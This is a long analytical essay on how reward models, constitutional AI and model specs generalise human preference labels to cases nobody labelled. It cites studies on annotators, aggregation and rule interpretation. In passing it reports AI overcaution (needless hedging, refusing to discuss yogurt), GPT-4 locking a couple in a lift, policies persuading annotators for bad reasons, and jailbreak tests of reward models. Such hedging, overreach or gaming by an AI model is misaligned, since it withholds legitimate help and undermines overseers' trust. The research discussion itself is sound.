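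One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the display. They imagine someone with the same feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge and reasoning ability. This person knows that putting the cake at the front makes it more tempting, but may still be more tempted by it there, and choosing the cake involves no false belief or invalid reasoning. Better reasoning doesn't have to produce the same choice in both displays, so it may not reveal a hidden preference for either food.

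This is a serious objection to extrapolating preferences about the 300-year career, where both frames draw attention to something the annotator cares about. It is a weak objection to correcting the label on the payroll program, because an annotator can be wrong about what a program does without having an inner rational agent. They only need to want people paid correctly and falsely believe that the program does this. The objection also applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's rule than to many others, since the rule relies on actual choices and can leave options unranked. It applies more each time the developer discards a choice for a reason other than a factual mistake.

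### How far values carry

The developer also has to predict the idealised preference, and reflection may become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raised this worry in December 2018 in a post now listed under *Human-AI Safety*. AI systems that work well on familiar cases can fail badly on unfamiliar ones or on inputs designed to fool them, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. In the later discussion, he suggested that human values probably "make sense" only in a small region of possible situations and are more or less random outside it.

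One participant asked how people's values could be wrong by their own standard. Dai replied that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour as someone's real values and then maximise it. He also suggested that people apply their values to their mental picture of a situation, not to the situation itself. If a situation is strange enough, they can't form a usable picture, so their values may have nothing to apply to.

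Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with AI systems was weaker than it looked. Shah agreed that people's quick intuitions would often be badly wrong in new environments, but said that people can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved. Dai answered that explicit reasoning can still be wrong for a long time, and that some false arguments may be extremely persuasive. People can check intuition and reasoning against each other, but the two sometimes err in the same direction. Shah agreed on balance that such arguments probably exist, but still thought the record of human reasoning made the case less clear-cut.

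Shah's point is strongest for factual questions, where bad reasoning eventually produces results that reveal the mistake. An engineer who miscalculates a bridge, for example, finds out when it collapses. The point also covers many simple extensions of a settled value. People who think employees should be paid for the hours they work can apply that view to a kind of firm that doesn't exist yet. Shah's point gives less support to a verdict on 300-year careers, because no similar failure would show that the reasoning was wrong.

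Dai argued that a system built to accept correction from people could be less safe if those people's judgement was unreliable. Christiano answered that the system could defer to a suitable idealisation of those people, or to people in a safe environment, rather than to people as they are in the real world. Dai responded that even idealised people wouldn't be perfectly safe. Shah also had doubts, because in many circumstances Shah would trust real people with something at stake over idealised people reasoning from a distance.

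Christiano's suggestion helps with tiredness, pressure and manipulation, which a calmer setting could reduce. But it assumes that there is a suitable idealisation to defer to, and Carlsmith's examples give reason to doubt that. Christiano also acknowledged that deliberating correctly is hard, and much harder than manipulating someone's values.

Training makes this problem worse. A policy rewarded for approval from a simulated, well-informed annotator will tend to produce arguments that persuade that annotator for bad reasons, just as a policy trained against an ordinary reward model tends to produce answers that the model scores too highly. New labels can't correct these errors directly, because no real annotator has gone through the reflection being simulated.

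### Correcting a belief and developing a value

Idealising a person's preferences can mean correcting a false belief while leaving their aim alone, or deciding what their aim should become. The case for correcting beliefs is much stronger.

The tenancy brief mostly needs the first. The annotator wants the tenant to stay out of arrears and doesn't know that the notice period on page 41 is out of date. Once they know, they will probably reject the brief. That one fact is enough, and the order in which they learn other facts about housing law should hardly matter. The developer can test the prediction by telling a sample of annotators about the amendment. In cases like this, the extrapolated label records the annotator's preference better than the original does, if the supposed fact is true and annotators don't overreact to it.

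Yudkowsky gives a good rule for people who want to help a friend based on what the friend would prefer if they knew more. The helper shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He applied this rule to people and not to a superintelligence, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives. The rule seems right for AI developers too, since they share these faults and their reward models also extrapolate unreliably.

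Many of the cases that make idealisation attractive involve more than correcting a factual mistake. Carlsmith lists eight, and he thinks that basically only one is a straightforward factual mistake, in which a man cares about the happiness of a puppy that is really a simple robot. In another, someone knows that the price of a grand piano would save several lives, but would give the money away only after imagining those lives more vividly. It may be better to choose after imagining them, but imagining the music vividly might have led the person to buy the piano, so a developer who includes only one of the two helps shape the result.

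When people have to develop a value, extrapolation is better at ruling options out than at choosing among the rest. Versions of a person who disagree about nearly everything may still all refuse to let employers own their workers. Yudkowsky likewise wanted distant future selves to have more power to stop something than to demand it. If those selves very probably placed enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that might be a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make people fill their lives with them. For the 300-year career, a developer could reasonably train a system to avoid what nearly every plausible version of the annotators would reject. To score precisely how much they would prefer a 50-year limit to no limit, the developer would need much more agreement among those versions than anyone has shown to exist.

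The payroll example raises both kinds of question. Telling annotators about the fault corrects a belief. The imagined month in a payroll office changed what they cared about and led most of them to choose the faulty program again. If they had instead spent the month at an advice centre for underpaid workers, and only 2% still chose the faulty program, the score gap would be −3.89, compared with +0.41 after the payroll office. Both groups would know about the fault and would have learned something true about payroll, but each might think the other had spent the month in the wrong place.

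## Who decides where the labels run out

The payroll office and the advice centre would give the developer two groups of well-informed annotators who disagree. Someone has to choose between the groups or combine their judgments, and someone also has to decide about every answer that nobody labelled. The annotators, the people who write their instructions, the users, the wider public or the developer could decide.

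A group can influence a system without controlling what it does in a particular case. One test of control is whether the system's treatment of an unlabelled case would have changed to match the group's preferences if those preferences had been different. By this test, annotators who judge boiler letters probably control how the system scores other boiler letters. Their preferences also affect the scores of condolence letters, but the annotators don't control those scores, because the direction of the effect can depend on the pretrained model.

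### Forty contractors and a shared chat room

InstructGPT is old, but OpenAI described its labelers in unusual detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, it usually had only one contractor label each comparison, although two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

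The researchers shaped the labels too. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. The same person could therefore judge the same two answers in opposite ways, depending on the instructions.

Instructions can also have effects that their writers didn't want. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately because too many factors were involved. The researchers suspect that contractors had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. The instruction affected a case that nobody had labelled,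 but the answer didn't match the writers' preference, since they presumably wanted a straight answer.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether labels from some people predict the choices of others. They split the contractors into five groups and tested a reward model on each group after training it on the other four groups' labels. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of people whose labels they had learned from, and 69.6% of the choices of people left out. A separate set of contractors, who hadn't taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

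This is good evidence that the score didn't just reflect the tastes of particular individuals. But the new people came from the same vendors, so the result doesn't show whether the labels would also predict the choices of people like payroll engineers or tenants facing eviction.

The test provides even less evidence about new kinds of output, because everyone judged answers to similar prompts. Ouyang and colleagues offer only examples of how the model handles those. More than 96% of their data was in English, yet InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. The researchers chose the prompts by hand, and the answer they show about code wasn't quite right. The test also measured success by agreement with annotators, so a reward model that favoured the faulty payroll program would have passed if the people left out had overlooked the overtime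 fault as well.

### What users can add

Users influence training through the prompts they write. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, whom the company admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. These prompts determined what the comparisons were about, but contractors decided which answers were better, and they had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues add that customers and end users can disagree. For example, a company may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform when its users don't want to.

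Users can also state a preference that nobody collected. A tenant can explain that the landlord is their uncle and that the letter should be gentle. This works only if training has rewarded answers that fit such requests. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested how well 24 reward models identify such answers. For each of 1,097 tasks, AI models wrote four answers in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made one of the answers the most suitable. In an example about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a workshop for teenagers.

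The best reward model gave the suitable answer the highest score only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best accuracy on pairs of answers was 69.97%. Because AI models wrote the material and people inspected only a fifth of it, real users might not always agree about which answer was suitable. But every prompt included the preference, and reward models are unlikely to do better when users don't state their preferences.

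A stated wish is at least up to date, whereas *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes annotators' preferences as a static snapshot that the system keeps optimising for while users and the world change. But people who never use the system, such as the landlord who receives the letter, cannot object through a prompt.

### How a majority can lose

When annotators disagree, ordinary training merges their choices into one score without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by adding up the shares of people who prefer it to each alternative. Their theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and that the number of labels is unlimited.

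Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares and set A's score to 0, B scores about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The reward model then predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% would. More labels wouldn't correct this, because no three scores fit all three comparisons.

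B wins only because C is included. If annotators had compared just A and B, A would have won 60 to 40. Whoever chooses the answers that annotators see can therefore change the winner by adding an answer that nobody ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, B's score would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win. Few people would bother for boiler letters, but an organised group might do it for answers about rent control.

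The Borda count is defensible here because B may be the better compromise. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. But the rule can neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including the information makes the answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. Including it adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but the answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value from such comparisons alone.

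Elections have a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an AI system, by contrast, has a vast number of possible outputs, and that the model changes while developers collect the data. The score of an unlabelled answer is therefore a prediction of how it would do in a hypothetical vote against unspecified alternatives. Each annotator may have influenced that prediction without a majority, or even one of them, agreeing with the result.

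Developers can see disagreement only if they collect several labels for the same pair. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched people's ratings less well where annotators' tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. With 25 judgements, a developer can see a split of 15 to 10, where a single label would show only a winner. But a sample of 25 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so that split could easily come from an evenly divided population.

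Annotators can also choose only among the outputs they are shown. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time. The answers formed two main clusters, and the larger one described time as a river. An annotator who preferred a different kind of metaphor would have had few to choose from.

### Replacing labels with a written text

Developers increasingly write down how they want a system to behave and have an AI model apply the text. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the best-known version, Anthropic's constitutional AI:

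1. People write a list of principles, called a constitution.
2. A model answers a wide range of prompts, including harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises it.
3. The developer trains a model on the revised answers.
4. This model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge chooses the one in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle.
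5. The developer uses these choices as preference labels for reinforcement learning.

An AI judge can compare any two answers, including ones that no person has read, so a label is always available. But the people who write the judge's instructions, and the model that interprets them, then decide which answer is better, rather than the annotators. If annotators changed their minds about career limits, the judge's verdict would stay the same, whereas the developer might change it by rewriting the relevant sentence, provided the model interpreted the new wording as intended.

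The current texts are long and detailed. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the constitution crucial to training and explains the company's reasons for its intentions, but says that Claude's outputs may fall short of it. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) notes that the document has 84 pages and is written primarily for Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to create training data and rank responses. The constitution relies more on principles than on rigid rules but includes some absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons.

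OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI revises the spec regularly, and its *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026.

### Whether a text extrapolates better than examples

One sentence of written guidance can cover a whole kind of case that the labels missed. In 2022, someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. OpenAI's August 2026 update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, so the same guidance can apply to the question about socks and to one about a tenancy law that doesn't exist. Unlike a label, which records only which answer was preferred, written guidance can also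 explain the purpose of a rule, which helps with new cases.

But words also have to be applied to cases their writers didn't foresee. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting people come to harm. After GPT-4 learned of a lockdown over a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and it locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them because keeping them there now seemed more harmful. Both decisions were compatible with the laws, which hadn't changed.

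He and colleagues then measured how consistently models interpret rules. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier principles for Claude and asked five open models whether answers in 1,000 real conversations followed each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of them.

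This measure of agreement is demanding, because if each of the five models independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the cases. The models often disagreed less when told how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, but someone must then choose the method of interpretation.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the Model Spec with requests that forced a choice between two values. Three AI models from different companies judged whether 5,000 answers complied with the spec. Any two of them agreed 68–77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

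One parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the resulting outline because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Both responses rest on defensible readings of a duty to be factual. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the related point that annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion when principles conflict or leave gaps.

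Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and compliance is better with everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts. GPT-4o followed the Model Spec on 72% of them and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The grader, also an OpenAI model, worked better when each prompt came with a short note explaining what compliance meant, although in theory the Model Spec should have been enough. Those notes partly serve as labels, because they specify what the text means one case at a time.

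These studies show that a text leaves a lot to its reader's judgment, but they don't compare a text with examples. To do that, researchers could have people label thousands of cases by applying a text, train one model on the labels and give another the text itself. They could then compare both models' verdicts on a new kind of case with those of the text's writers.

A text probably extrapolates better when it names something the model already understands, such as a false premise. "Payroll software must pay people correctly" covers the program with the overtime fault, though the judge still has to find the fault. A text is less likely to help when values conflict. If it said to be even-handed about 300-year careers, the judge would still have to decide what even-handed means, and several judges might agree only because pretraining gave them the same value biases.

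The developer's preferences determine the outcome in more unlabelled cases than anyone else's, because the developer chooses the annotators, their instructions, the answers they compare, the AI judge and the text it applies. But this control also depends on the judge interpreting the text as the developer intended. If it doesn't, it may reach a verdict that nobody wanted.

### Letting the public write the rules

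The public could help write a text with so much authority. He et al. describe an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which about 1,000 adults in the United States proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements that won enough agreement within the opinion groups they had identified, and turned them into training principles. Unlike votes on particular answers, these principles can apply to answers nobody has seen, so they give the public's preferences at least a way to govern those answers.

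Some proposals were contradictory or unserious, such as one that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. Organisers can filter these out, though they may also remove unpopular but sincere views. A harder problem is that people agree most easily on vague rules. He and colleagues criticise several phrases, including "most acceptable", as too vague to guide a system. Tenants and landlords could both vote for the "most acceptable" response and still disagree about whether to advise a rent strike. The model's interpretation would then decide. In law, appeals and precedents limit how freely judges can interpret a vague statute, but constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards. The public could also vote on particular cases, but those votes would be preference labels, which would not cover every case either.

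### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems in the first place. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Annotators usually answer questions such as how well a response follows instructions. Their labels are judgements that something is good of its kind, not reports of what they want for themselves.
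2. These judgements belong to a particular context, so a reward model trained on them is unlikely to be a good guide outside it.
3. People's own preferences can't fill the gap, because they change over time, leave some options unranked and may be unacceptable to others.
4. An AI system should therefore follow norms that suit its role, such as the role of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms.

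The first step fits the payroll program well. Annotators who pick the better program are trying to apply a standard for payroll software, and a program that miscalculates overtime fails that standard even if 80% of annotators choose it. A norm can therefore apply to an output that nobody judged correctly. The second step depends on how broad a context is, since labels on boiler letters surely tell us something about letters asking for other repairs.

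Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have a sensible answer for the 300-year career. In their view, a good assistant doesn't extend preferences from one context to another without good reason, or pretend to know which option is better when they may be incomparable. It would help the government understand the choice but leave the decision to the government.

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Ghafouri and colleagues object that the procedure may endorse harmful values if the people negotiating hold them. They would set minimum standards that no agreement can override, but someone would have to decide what those standards are.

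A more basic difficulty is that the proposed negotiation among everyone affected hasn't taken place, and until it does, the developer decides what a good assistant does. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests approximating what people would agree to when a full negotiation would take too many resources. This is reasonable when people's interests are clear. When they aren't, predicting the agreement is much like predicting a preference that nobody has formed.

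### Asking or abstaining

A system could also ask for help or decline to choose when the labels give little guidance, but it would first need to recognise those cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. They trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, which mix labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers.

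An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A version of the new method that ranked answers by the low end of their score range ranked the harmful answer higher for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

These ranges reflect disagreement among the labels, so a range could be narrow even for a subject that nobody labelled. A developer would also need a measure of uncertainty from limited data, such as the upper and lower bounds that *RewardUQ* requires.

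The system also has to decide when a question is worth the trouble. Suppose its guess is wrong with probability q, a mistake costs L and asking costs c. If the reply would prevent the mistake, asking is worthwhile when:

q × L > c

Suppose answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. A 20% chance of getting the tone of a boiler letter wrong, at a cost of $1, doesn't justify asking, because the expected loss is only 20 cents. If there is a 5% chance that an error in the tenancy brief leads to $2,000 of arrears, the expected loss is $100, so the question is justified.

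But the reply helps only if the person asked knows the answer. The tenant can tell the system how much risk is acceptable, but probably not whether the notice period has changed. The system should ask a lawyer about that. When the system asks someone about the 300-year career, the wording of the question could create the preference that the system then reports.

Abstaining avoids inventing a preference, but it isn't neutral. The policies that refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt were no use to anyone who asked, and a tenant who gets no brief may follow worse advice and stop paying rent. If the system declines to recommend a career limit, the government will probably keep its existing rules, which may favor people who already have jobs over those waiting for one. The developer also sets the penalties in the formula, and has a commercial reason to set the penalty for a mistake too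 low, since users may leave a system that keeps asking questions.
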